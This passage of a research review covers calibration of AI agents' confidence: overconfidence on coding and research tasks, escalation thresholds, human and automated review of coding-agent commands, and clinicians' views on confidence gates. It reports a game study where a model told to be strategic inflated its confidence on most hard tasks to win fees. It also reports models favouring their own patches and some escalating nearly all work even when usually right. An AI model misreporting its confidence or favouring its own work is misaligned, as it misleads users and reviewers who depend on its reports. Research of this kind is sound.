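The bug hunt improved GPT's estimates no more than subtracting 12 points from each would have. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates with Platt scaling calibrated them far better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt. But the ordinary estimates barely distinguish successful patches from failed ones (AUROC 0.58), so nearly all of the rescaled estimates probably lie close to 35%, which would make them almost useless for deciding which patches to merge.

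The larger drop on failed patches for Gemini and Claude suggests that the bug hunt found real problems, though neither difference is statistically significant. The bug hunt also cost more than twice as much, at $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

Asking several models doesn't correct overconfidence if they are all overconfident. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of these shared predictions were correct. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those. Part of that improvement comes from predicting failure more often, which raises accuracy when most attempts fail.

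An agent that reviews its own model's work might also be biased toward it. In a small comparison using 25 patches, both GPT and Gemini rated GPT's patches higher, and GPT did solve more tasks. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%.

### Confidence during the work

If confidence fell when an attempt was going wrong, a team could stop the agent early and avoid paying for the remaining steps. Kaddour and colleagues tested whether it does by asking for estimates of the chance of success when the agent had used 25%, 50% and 75% of its steps.

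| | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps | Finished patch | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Every model's confidence fell, but by about the same amount on successes and failures. The average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38 points). GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 between the first and last checkpoints, but its AUROC was 0.53 at both, so the improvement came entirely from lower confidence estimates. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

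Claude's average estimate of success rose from 17% to 61% when the estimating agent saw a finished patch. An approval threshold of 50% would probably have escalated most of Claude's runs at the last checkpoint and accepted most of its patches shortly afterward.

Barkan and colleagues found nearly the opposite trend. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier collection of real software issues, with a limit of 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers told it they would judge the accuracy of these estimates, not whether it solved the task. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

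The Sonnet models' confidence first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which raised AUROC in the early steps. It then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and AUROC fell below its starting value. For several Sonnet models, AUROC recovered when a final prompt asked them to reflect on the submitted answer. Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting than after their first tool call. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

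The two studies may disagree about the direction of the trend because they asked different agents. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, which might take each completed step as progress. Kaddour and colleagues asked an outside agent and prompted it to consider whether the run showed signs of confusion. The models and tasks also differed, so this explanation is only a guess.

The kind of task matters too. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open-weight models on research questions that often took 20 or more web searches and page visits. Halfway through, average confidence was 77% but the success rate was 31%, and no measure of confidence had a mean AUROC above 0.60. At the end, the models' stated confidence had a mean AUROC of 0.85.

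Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to path switching, in which an agent drops one line of search and starts another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors and reported 70% confidence, then 65%. It found the answer only after changing its approach twice, so its early confidence ratings applied to searches it later abandoned. On BrowseComp, the benchmark this question comes from, 87% of runs included at least one detectable switch. Confidence was almost unrelated to success before the last switch but moderately related to success five steps after it.

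An agent that has already changed files can't change direction so easily. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, three of the same models changed direction less often, and their AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point and between 0.79 and 0.87 by the end. The near-chance results in Kaddour and colleagues' study therefore don't hold for agents in general. An agent answering a research question can also check a candidate answer against every clue in the question, which is harder to do when success depends on hidden tests.

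Even the good ranking at the end of a research run doesn't make an ordinary gate safe. On average, 62% of runs failed. A gate at 80% would have caught only 46% of the failures, and a gate at 90% would have caught 76%. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about half of the runs that passed the 80% gate would have been right, and about two-thirds of those that passed the 90% gate.

### Predictions from the task description

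Before any work starts, an agent can judge only the task and its own ability. Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task first and then report their confidence in the answer. They also warned the models in the prompt that failing a task after predicting success would be a very serious mistake.

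Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by likelihood of success. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed to rank the tasks better, but the GPT and Llama families showed no such trend. In a separate experiment with paid contracts, the models still overestimated themselves after repeated failures.

Suvarna and colleagues asked models for the same kind of prediction on longer tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a code repository. They compared GLM-5.2 with Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, two models small enough to run on a consumer device. For each task, they averaged five predictions and measured the success rate over 32 attempts. Each prediction below is the success rate plus the published overconfidence.

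| Model | Solved, easier benchmark | Predicted | Solved, harder benchmark | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

All three models lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but by less than their success rates fell. Overconfidence rose from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, from 22 to 24 for Tmax-9B and from 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B. This pattern fits a very mild hard–easy effect. Sensitivity to difficulty was between 0.8 and 0.9, compared with 0.56 for the models on LifeEval and 0.37 for Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's untrained subjects. With about 100 tasks in each benchmark, a rise of 2 or 3 points could also be due to chance.

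On an average task, each model's error was close to constant, which is the easiest kind of error for a team to correct. The error was not constant on single tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success on a task that involved authenticating a network connection. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B never solved it.

The study also tested how well the models judge finished attempts when task difficulty is held constant. Each model read 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same task and picked the one it judged most likely to have succeeded. On the easier benchmark, a random pick would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. GLM-5.2 was right 65% of the time and Qwen3.5-9B, judging its own attempts, 54%, so both could somewhat distinguish good attempts from bad ones. On one task, however, Qwen3.5-9B rated 31 of its 32 attempts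 as successes when only one had worked.

### Ranking without calibration

An agent may be unsure because a task is difficult or because the request is vague, and a single confidence number doesn't distinguish the two. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents report two numbers at every step: their confidence in the chosen action and their uncertainty about what the user wanted. If uncertainty about the request reached 0.5, the agent had to ask for clarification.

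To test this, Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two benchmarks. For example, an instruction to put a mug in a particular place became "put a mug somewhere". On simulated household tasks, GPT-5.1 with a single confidence score caught 26% of the vague requests, and 64% of its questions were warranted. With two numbers, it caught 48%, and 94% of its questions were warranted. Using two numbers did better than the single score for all five models on a shopping benchmark and for four of the five on household tasks.

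On some benchmarks, confidence in the action was a decent guide to which runs would succeed. With the simplest prompt, GPT-5.1's confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.86 on online shopping and 0.85 on household tasks. On simulated versions of real websites, the AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. Calibration was poor throughout. ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across three prompts and five benchmarks, and all of the error came from overconfidence. Matsnev concludes that the scores can rank runs but need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities.

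Some of this overconfidence may come from comparing confidence in single actions with the outcome of the whole task. The prompts asked for confidence right after each action, and Matsnev defines it as confidence that the action moves the task forward. An agent could be 95% sure of that, be right, and still fail the task ten steps later. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for the chance of resolving the whole issue.

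Combining the steps introduces a different error. Multiplying the confidence of every step gave GPT-5.1 an AUROC of at least 0.90 on household tasks. Matsnev then replaced the confidence scores with random numbers, and the AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.94. Failed runs were longer, and multiplying more numbers below 1 gives a smaller product. (The published formula also takes a root that would remove most of this effect, so the calculation probably used the plain product.)

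Agents may have better information about their chances of success than they report. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success on Bash, SQL and Python tasks more accurately from the models' internal activations than from measures taken from the models' output.

### A hard–easy effect or overconfidence throughout

Most of these tasks were hard for the agents. The three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study solved between 22% and 35% of theirs. At such low success rates, an agent that is always overconfident and an agent with a strong hard–easy effect would both appear overconfident. Only tasks that an agent usually completes can distinguish the two, because the hard–easy effect predicts underconfidence on those tasks.

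The few results at higher success rates favor general overconfidence. GLM-5.2 solved 73% of the tasks but was still 13 points too confident. In Matsnev's experiments, the earlier GLM-4.7 completed 83% of the household tasks with the simplest prompt and was still overconfident, although the question about actions may have inflated its confidence. Only the estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 three-quarters of the way through its work were clearly underconfident.

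Comparing models can make the hard–easy effect look stronger than it is. Across Suvarna and colleagues' results, overconfidence falls from 41 points at a 22% success rate to 13 points at 73%, but most of that drop comes from comparing a weak model with a strong one. Within each model, overconfidence was only 2 or 3 points higher on harder tasks. Most likely, these agents were overconfident at every difficulty tested and showed at most a small hard–easy effect. Confidence may still track difficulty less well from task to task than between two benchmark averages.

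Testing newer agents could settle the question, because tasks that were hard a year ago no longer are. According to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*, Claude Fable 5 solves 80% of SWE-bench Pro. Suvarna and colleagues report that the best systems score 87% on their harder benchmark. An agent that solved 80% of its tasks but predicted 73%, the rate GPT-5.2-Codex predicted, would be underconfident. None of the experiments above tested agents at this level.

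Hard tasks are still available for comparison. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the leading models earned only 65% of the marks on work from the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and research planning. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard the group expects of its employees. With repeated attempts at each task, researchers could also use half of an agent's attempts to sort the tasks by difficulty and the other half to measure its success. Suvarna and colleagues' 32 attempts per task would already allow this for their three models.

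## How models and people act on confidence

Two agents with the same confidence can behave differently, because one may act when it is 60% sure and the other may ask for help unless it is 90% sure. A team that wants to predict when an agent will escalate needs to know both its confidence and its threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tried to infer both from behavior, without asking a model to state either as a number.

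Eight models predicted four kinds of binary decision taken from records of real human choices: whether a guest would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. After each prediction, the model saw its own answer and chose to implement it or escalate to a person.

In the main version, the prompt included a signal, the researchers' term for information about how predictable the case is. For a loan, the signal might be that 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700 were approved. Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but some escalated far more than others at the same accuracy.

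### Inferring a threshold and a belief

The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half of its cases. For example, if a model escalates 70% of cases when accuracy is 60% and 30% when accuracy is 90%, the line crosses 50% at an implicit threshold of 75%.

The same line can then show what accuracy the model's escalation rate seems to imply when the model has no signal. If the invented model escalates 34% of loan decisions without a signal, it is behaving as it would at an accuracy of 87%. If it is actually right 75% of the time, it is 12 points overconfident by this method.

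The last column below converts each threshold into the cost of an error that would justify it, using the formula for the optimal threshold.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
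| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line never falls to 50%, so the model would escalate most of its cases even if it were always right. None of the other thresholds is wrong in itself, because the prompts didn't specify how bad an error would be and the models had to guess. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini would go from an agent that treats an error as 11 times as bad as an escalation to one that treats it as about twice as bad. The company couldn't have predicted this change from the models' size or family.

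Without the signal, the models behaved as if they were right between 76% and 97% of the time on average, but they were right 75% to 80% of the time. They seemed overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition, where a condition is a slice of one task, such as loan applicants with high credit scores. Higher confidence didn't always mean less caution. Mixtral 8x7B behaved as if it were right 97% of the time, the highest of any model, but still escalated most of its work.

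GPT-5-mini looks almost perfectly calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, because its large errors mostly cancel out. It underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one set of loans and overestimated it by 27 points on one set of comments. If it were right about 90% of the time on those loans, it would act as if it were right 52% of the time, just below its threshold, and unnecessarily escalate about half of them. Qwen3.5-9B's estimates ranged from 2 points too low to 41 points too high, so its large errors were all overestimates.

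### What the inference assumes

The method assumes that a model escalates only when it has low confidence in its answer. A model might also escalate loan decisions because refusing someone credit seems serious, or act freely on comments because a mistaken label seems minor. The method would count either habit as a difference in confidence. GPT-5-mini's errors fit this pattern, so part of the 65-point range could be a difference in caution.

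A fifth set of decisions suggests that the subject does matter. The models predicted whom an out-of-control car should spare, and escalated between 68% and 98% of these dilemmas even with the signal. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were right 61% of the time, above its implicit threshold of 56%, so it should have acted on most of them, but it escalated 68%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju describe the high rates as a sensible response to questions with no objectively correct answer. That is reasonable, but it means that something other than expected accuracy affected the decision.

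The method also assumes that a missing signal changes only the model's estimate of its accuracy, although a model could become more cautious because it has less information. It also assumes that escalation falls steadily as accuracy rises, which wasn't true of several models. Where escalation barely changes with accuracy, a small change in the escalation rate produces a large change in the inferred belief. The largest errors for each model are selected from dozens of conditions, so they probably include some of this noise.

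The reason an agent escalates loans matters when a team tries to change how often it does so. Correcting the model's confidence won't help if the model is escalating because loans seem important. The reason matters much less to a team that only wants to know how often the agent will escalate, because the escalation rate is what it will see in use.

### Telling a model what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two of the models that a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, so a model should act only when its chance of being correct is above 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice with the signal still in the prompt.

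| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The scores without stated costs are hard to blame on the models, because the prompt didn't specify which threshold to use. In the last row, the prompt supplied an accuracy figure and the cost of an error, and the model only had to compare the two, yet GPT-5-mini still got about one decision in eight wrong. Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning without stated costs made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less, so its score stayed the same.

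Fine-tuning worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost, and escalating if the result was above 1. The trained model made almost every decision correctly across six cost ratios and several wordings of the costs. It was also right every time on the film task, which it hadn't seen in training.

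When the researchers removed the signal, the model's score dropped to about 84% on hotel bookings and loans. Training had taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one, so it kept following the template with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. This is good enough when an error is 50 times as bad as an escalation, because the threshold for acting without escalating is then 98% and almost any reasonable estimate is below it. When an error is 4 times as bad, the right decision depends on the estimate, and the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

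### Nine contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested the same link between belief and action with stated costs and no signal. Besides the coding experiments already described, they offered each model nine contracts in a row, each a short Python task that paid $1 for a correct solution and cost $1 for a wrong one. The model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the prompt, so the model could learn from them.

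The researchers fixed the success rate at 50% by building all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, using 271 tasks that every model they were testing could solve and 193 that none could. Accepting every offer therefore earns nothing on average, as does declining every offer. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per offer. The researchers adjusted the tasks slightly for two models released later.

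This selection left out 676 of the 1,140 tasks in the benchmark, including all those that some models could solve and others couldn't. The remaining tasks were clearly within the models' ability or clearly beyond it, which should have made the choice easier than usual. The prompt also included instructions to decline any contract the models weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

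All the models stayed overconfident. By the ninth offer they had typically seen about half of their accepted contracts fail, but they still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most of the early offers but only about half by the fifth, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience.

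Most of this improvement came from declining more work. AUROC improved only slightly for most models, and for Sonnet 3.5 not at all. It may seem odd that a model can earn more without getting better at choosing. The average profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a_s - a_f)$$

dollars, where $a_s$ is the share of solvable contracts that the model accepts and $a_f$ is the share of unsolvable ones. Suppose it starts by accepting 95% of the solvable contracts and 85% of the unsolvable ones, for a profit of 5 cents per offer. With a stricter cut-off on the same confidence scores, it might accept 65% and 35%, for a profit of 15 cents. The scores already contained that information, but the model's cut-off had been too low to use it. A model whose scores contained no information would gain nothing by declining more.

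Declining also carried no penalty here. In ordinary use, someone else has to do the work that an agent declines, so an agent that became more cautious without getting better at choosing what to decline might leave its owner no better off.

### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose sensibly given what they believed, and lost money because their beliefs were too optimistic. To check whether the choices were sensible, they grouped the offers to each model by how much money it had at the time and looked for a confidence level that separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. Nearly all the decisions fitted such a cut-off.

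The fit is real, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Each model wrote its confidence and its decision in the same line of text, so it may have chosen the decision to match the number it had just written. A model that accepts almost everything will also fit a low cut-off almost perfectly, regardless of why it accepts.

The researchers then worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the cut-off $p$, a model with $w$ dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

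$$p\,u(w+1) + (1-p)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

where $u$ is the value it places on each sum. They report that $u$ rises with money for every model, as it should for a rational agent. But the equation guarantees this. Rearranging it gives

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\big[u(w) - u(w-1)\big]$$

so once one extra dollar has a positive value, all of them do, for any cut-off between 0 and 100%. This part of the test could not have failed.

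The cut-offs were above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. A cut-off of 80%, for example, would mean that each extra dollar was worth only a quarter of the one before, which is extreme risk aversion for $1 stakes. The models may instead have learned to discount their own confidence estimates. Sonnet 3.5 saw many of its confident predictions fail and began to decline contracts, while the confidence it reported fell only a little. An agent that knew it succeeded only 55% of the time when it reported 80% confidence would behave the same way. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but if the second is right, an agent's actions may be better calibrated than its reported confidence.

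Either way, the main conclusion probably holds. A model that used a 50% cut-off with accurate estimates would have made money from the start, and these models had a reason and an instruction to be accurate.

### What people infer from wording

Often a person reads the agent's answer and decides whether to rely on it, usually without seeing a probability. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested how well people judge a model's accuracy from its wording alone. The 301 participants read questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, mostly on subjects the participants didn't know, and GPT-4o mini answered short trivia questions.

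People generally overestimated the accuracy of the model's answers. They were also worse than the model's token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so the model had information about its errors that its explanations didn't convey. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

The researchers then had the models open each explanation with a phrase expressing low, medium or high confidence. When they matched the phrase to the model's token probability, people's estimates became better calibrated and people got better at spotting errors. So people respond to expressions of doubt when the doubt is informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that if a model hedges every answer, the hedges don't help readers judge which answers to trust.

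Part of the original overestimate may be a form of the hard–easy effect. To get an even spread of model confidence, Steyvers and colleagues included many more questions the models were unsure about than a model would normally face, and the three models got only 50% to 63% of the final questions right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right as often as it usually is would overestimate it on such a set, for the same reason that Moore and Healy's test-takers overestimated their scores on hard quizzes. Question difficulty can't explain the effect of explanation length, though, because the questions were the same for long and short explanations.

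### How closely people check coding agents

Coding agents provide the best field data on what people do when an agent asks for permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's requests to run a command, but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting. A quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission checks switched off.

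A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because a careful reviewer should approve nearly all commands if only one in a thousand is dangerous. To test whether people notice dangerous commands, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

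An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The check is a separate classifier that looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. It hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and they deserve some caution. The testers worked in a practice environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them, so they had less reason to read closely than people working on their own projects. The company also doesn't report the experiment's false-alarm rate, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the bad commands. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% within sessions is hard to attribute to the setting alone, and is what one would expect from people who have approved dozens of harmless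 requests in a row.

Inattentive reviewers lower the right threshold far more than the 5% error rate in the earlier example did. If a reviewer catches a share $r$ of the agent's errors and approves everything else, escalating is worthwhile only when $r(1-p)\,c_w$ exceeds $c_\ell$, so the threshold becomes

$$\tau = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{r\,c_w}$$

When an error is ten times as bad as an escalation and the reviewer catches every error, the agent should escalate whenever its confidence is below 90%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold falls to 26%, and the agent should act alone on almost everything. In practice, a reviewer who clicks through requests also spends very little time on them, which lowers $c_\ell$ and raises the threshold again. But sending more requests to the same person will tend to lower $r$, so an underconfident agent can make its reviewer less useful.

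People seem to give coding agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grew with use. The default has since moved toward more freedom too, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists an automated check as the starting mode on every plan.

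Users who approve everything in advance may still check the results. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that users in real coding sessions corrected the agent after about 46% of their prompts but interrupted it while it was working in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, so most of the oversight came from people noticing problems afterward.

That works for a wrong color on a web page, but some errors are hard to see in a finished product. In the same study, code introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per thousand lines in sessions where the agent wrote everything, 0.15 where people and the agent wrote it together, and 0.12 where people wrote it alone. The projects may also have differed, so the agent's freedom may not explain the whole gap.

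### What prescribers want from a confidence gate

Doctors have more to lose from an agent's mistakes, and some may soon have to decide whether to let one prescribe. Utah is running a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe, mostly from a single hospital system, about agents that prescribe without a clinician reviewing each decision.

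About two-thirds (67.4%) said they would not permit such an agent without a calibrated confidence gate, though they would not necessarily accept one with a gate. No more than 5% supported letting an agent autonomously write new prescriptions or refill high-risk drugs. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions.

The clinicians also compared two agents with an agent that never escalates, on a scale where 1 meant much less safe, 3 about the same and 5 much safer. An agent with a calibrated gate averaged 3.71. One with an uncalibrated gate averaged 2.06, so they thought a badly calibrated gate was worse than none. That was true in the earlier example with two domains in reversed order, but an agent whose confidence is uniformly too high still escalates some of its worst cases. The labels "calibrated" and "uncalibrated" in the question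 may have led the clinicians toward this answer.

When an agent does escalate, clinicians want different things depending on why it is unsure, which a single confidence score can't show. When the evidence supported several treatments equally well, 71% wanted to see the options side by side and 15% wanted no recommendation. When the agent had seen too few similar patients, only 37% wanted the options and 47% wanted no recommendation.

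Survey respondents also judged who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to the drug. In all four scenarios, they held organizations more responsible than the clinician or patient. When a clinician had reviewed and approved the prescription, respondents blamed the clinician 0.16 points less on a scale from 0 to 5 if the agent had reported high confidence. The difference is small, but it gives clinicians a reason to defer to a confident agent whether or not its confidence is accurate.

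These are opinions about a hypothetical system, and the coding data suggest that the requirements people set for a gate may not reliably predict how carefully they will review what it sends them.

### When an agent gains from sounding sure

In the contract experiment, inflated confidence cost the models money, so it was most likely an honest error. An agent could also know its chances and overstate them to get the job. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) separates error from misreporting by telling the agent its true chance of success.

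In each of the game's two rounds, a user has a task worth 1. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50 and be certain to succeed, or delegate it to the agent for a fee of 0.10. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy for it (an 85% chance of success) or hard (a 15% chance), then reports one of those two numbers. If the user delegates, the agent collects the fee whether or not it succeeds. The user should delegate only if she thinks the chance of success is above 60%.

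Some agents in the game always report honestly, while others are strategic and report whatever pays best. The user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is, and she sees a result only if she delegates. The researchers prove that strategic agents won't always report honestly. If the user expected them to, she would blame a failure after an 85% report on bad luck, since 15% of easy tasks fail anyway. A strategic agent with a hard task would then have no reason to be honest, because it could report 85%, collect the fee and lose no trust when it failed.

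A penalty for failure, like the one in the contract experiment, could solve this. Paying the agent only for success wouldn't, because a 15% chance of a fee is still better than none.

Arghal and colleagues put gpt-oss-120b in the agent's role 4,000 times, varying how much the user trusted it and how much the second round mattered. It reported 85% confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, even though its information indicated that it would probably fail them. It almost never understated its confidence on the easy tasks, reporting 98% of them correctly. In situations where it should always bluff according to the theory, it did so 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

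Bluffing at this rate can cancel the benefit of having an agent. Compared with doing the task herself, the user gains 0.25 by delegating an easy task (0.85 − 0.10 − 0.50) and loses 0.45 by delegating a hard one. If half of the tasks are easy and she believes every report, she gains an average of about 0.12 per task from the easy tasks and loses about 0.13 from the bluffs.

The researchers estimate that the agent's reports destroy 68% of the gains from delegation for a user who takes them at face value, averaged over different levels of trust and ability. Most of that loss, 71%, would remain even if the user knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because she can no longer tell from a report of 85% which tasks are easy. The experiment measured only first-round reports, so the estimate depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second round. That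 assumption accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss.

They also tried real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of answering correctly. It answered each question once under an ordinary prompt and once as a player in the game.

| | Ordinary prompt | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 82.2% | 85.8% |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9.6 | 19.2 |
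| Average confidence when right minus when wrong (points) | 28.5 | 13.9 |
| Accuracy of answers given at least 90% confidence | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher reported confidence. The rest came from lower accuracy, which the researchers couldn't explain. The loss of discrimination is better evidence of strategic reporting. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%, and a user with a 90% threshold would have accepted twice the share of wrong answers as before.

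In the game, the model also reported at least 60% confidence on 65% of the questions where it had reported less than 60% under the ordinary prompt. Regression toward the mean probably explains some of that rise, because the researchers picked these questions for their low first reports.

### How far the game resembles real use

The game's prompt came close to inviting the model to lie. It described the model as "STRATEGIC", stated that such an agent's report need not match the truth, and gave it the goal of maximizing its fees. A model that follows instructions might bluff in that role and report honestly in every other. The study used one model, two rounds and a simulated user who reasons perfectly. The bluffing rate on hard tasks also varied with the prompt's wording, from 56% to 86% across five versions of the game.

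The experiment shows that a language model can distort its confidence when its instructions reward it for doing so. It does not measure how often agents do this in ordinary work, where no prompt offers them a fee. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that most present-day agents probably have no hidden agenda against their users. They add that an agent may still learn to pursue a badly chosen reward, and they expect the situation to change once agents routinely work for other people and companies with interests of their own. An agent that bids for paid work would face incentives much like those in the game.

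In the game, a user who declines to delegate learns nothing about the agent, but a real team that escalates a patch can still have its reviewer record whether the patch would have worked. With enough of these records, the team can compare the agent's reported confidence with its results in each domain and correct for inflation, whether it comes from error or strategy. The correction can't recover information missing from the reports, such as which of the tasks reported at 100% were doubtful.

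Incentives could affect an agent without its user's knowledge. Arghal and colleagues point out that a provider can change how an agent reports its confidence through a system prompt, which contains a company's standing instructions to the model and is normally hidden from users. Two agents that run on the same model could then inflate their confidence by different amounts, and a user comparing them would see nothing in either answer that explained the difference.

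## Causes of miscalibration in models and attempts to correct it

Developers train a language model in two main stages: pretraining, where it learns to predict text, and post-training, where it learns to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of the overconfidence seems to come from post-training. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training damages their calibration even when it improves accuracy. OpenAI reported this for GPT-4.

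### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a student who wants a high score should always guess. Most benchmarks use the same grading. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the major benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

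This explains why models don't admit ignorance, but not all of their mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show that pretraining produces false statements even when the training text contains none. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could make these mistakes and still be calibrated if it gave them low confidence.

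Models rarely express uncertainty unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56). When models answered questions that lacked a necessary detail, they mentioned the gap or stated an assumption only 6% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are scored, because a few extra tests of hallucination can't outweigh dozens of benchmarks that reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $k$ points and an abstention scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $k/(1+k)$. This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty, as on AA-Omniscience, and 75% for a three-point penalty. A model would learn from this scoring when to answer, but a single penalty tests its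 confidence at only one threshold.

### Scoring confidence during training

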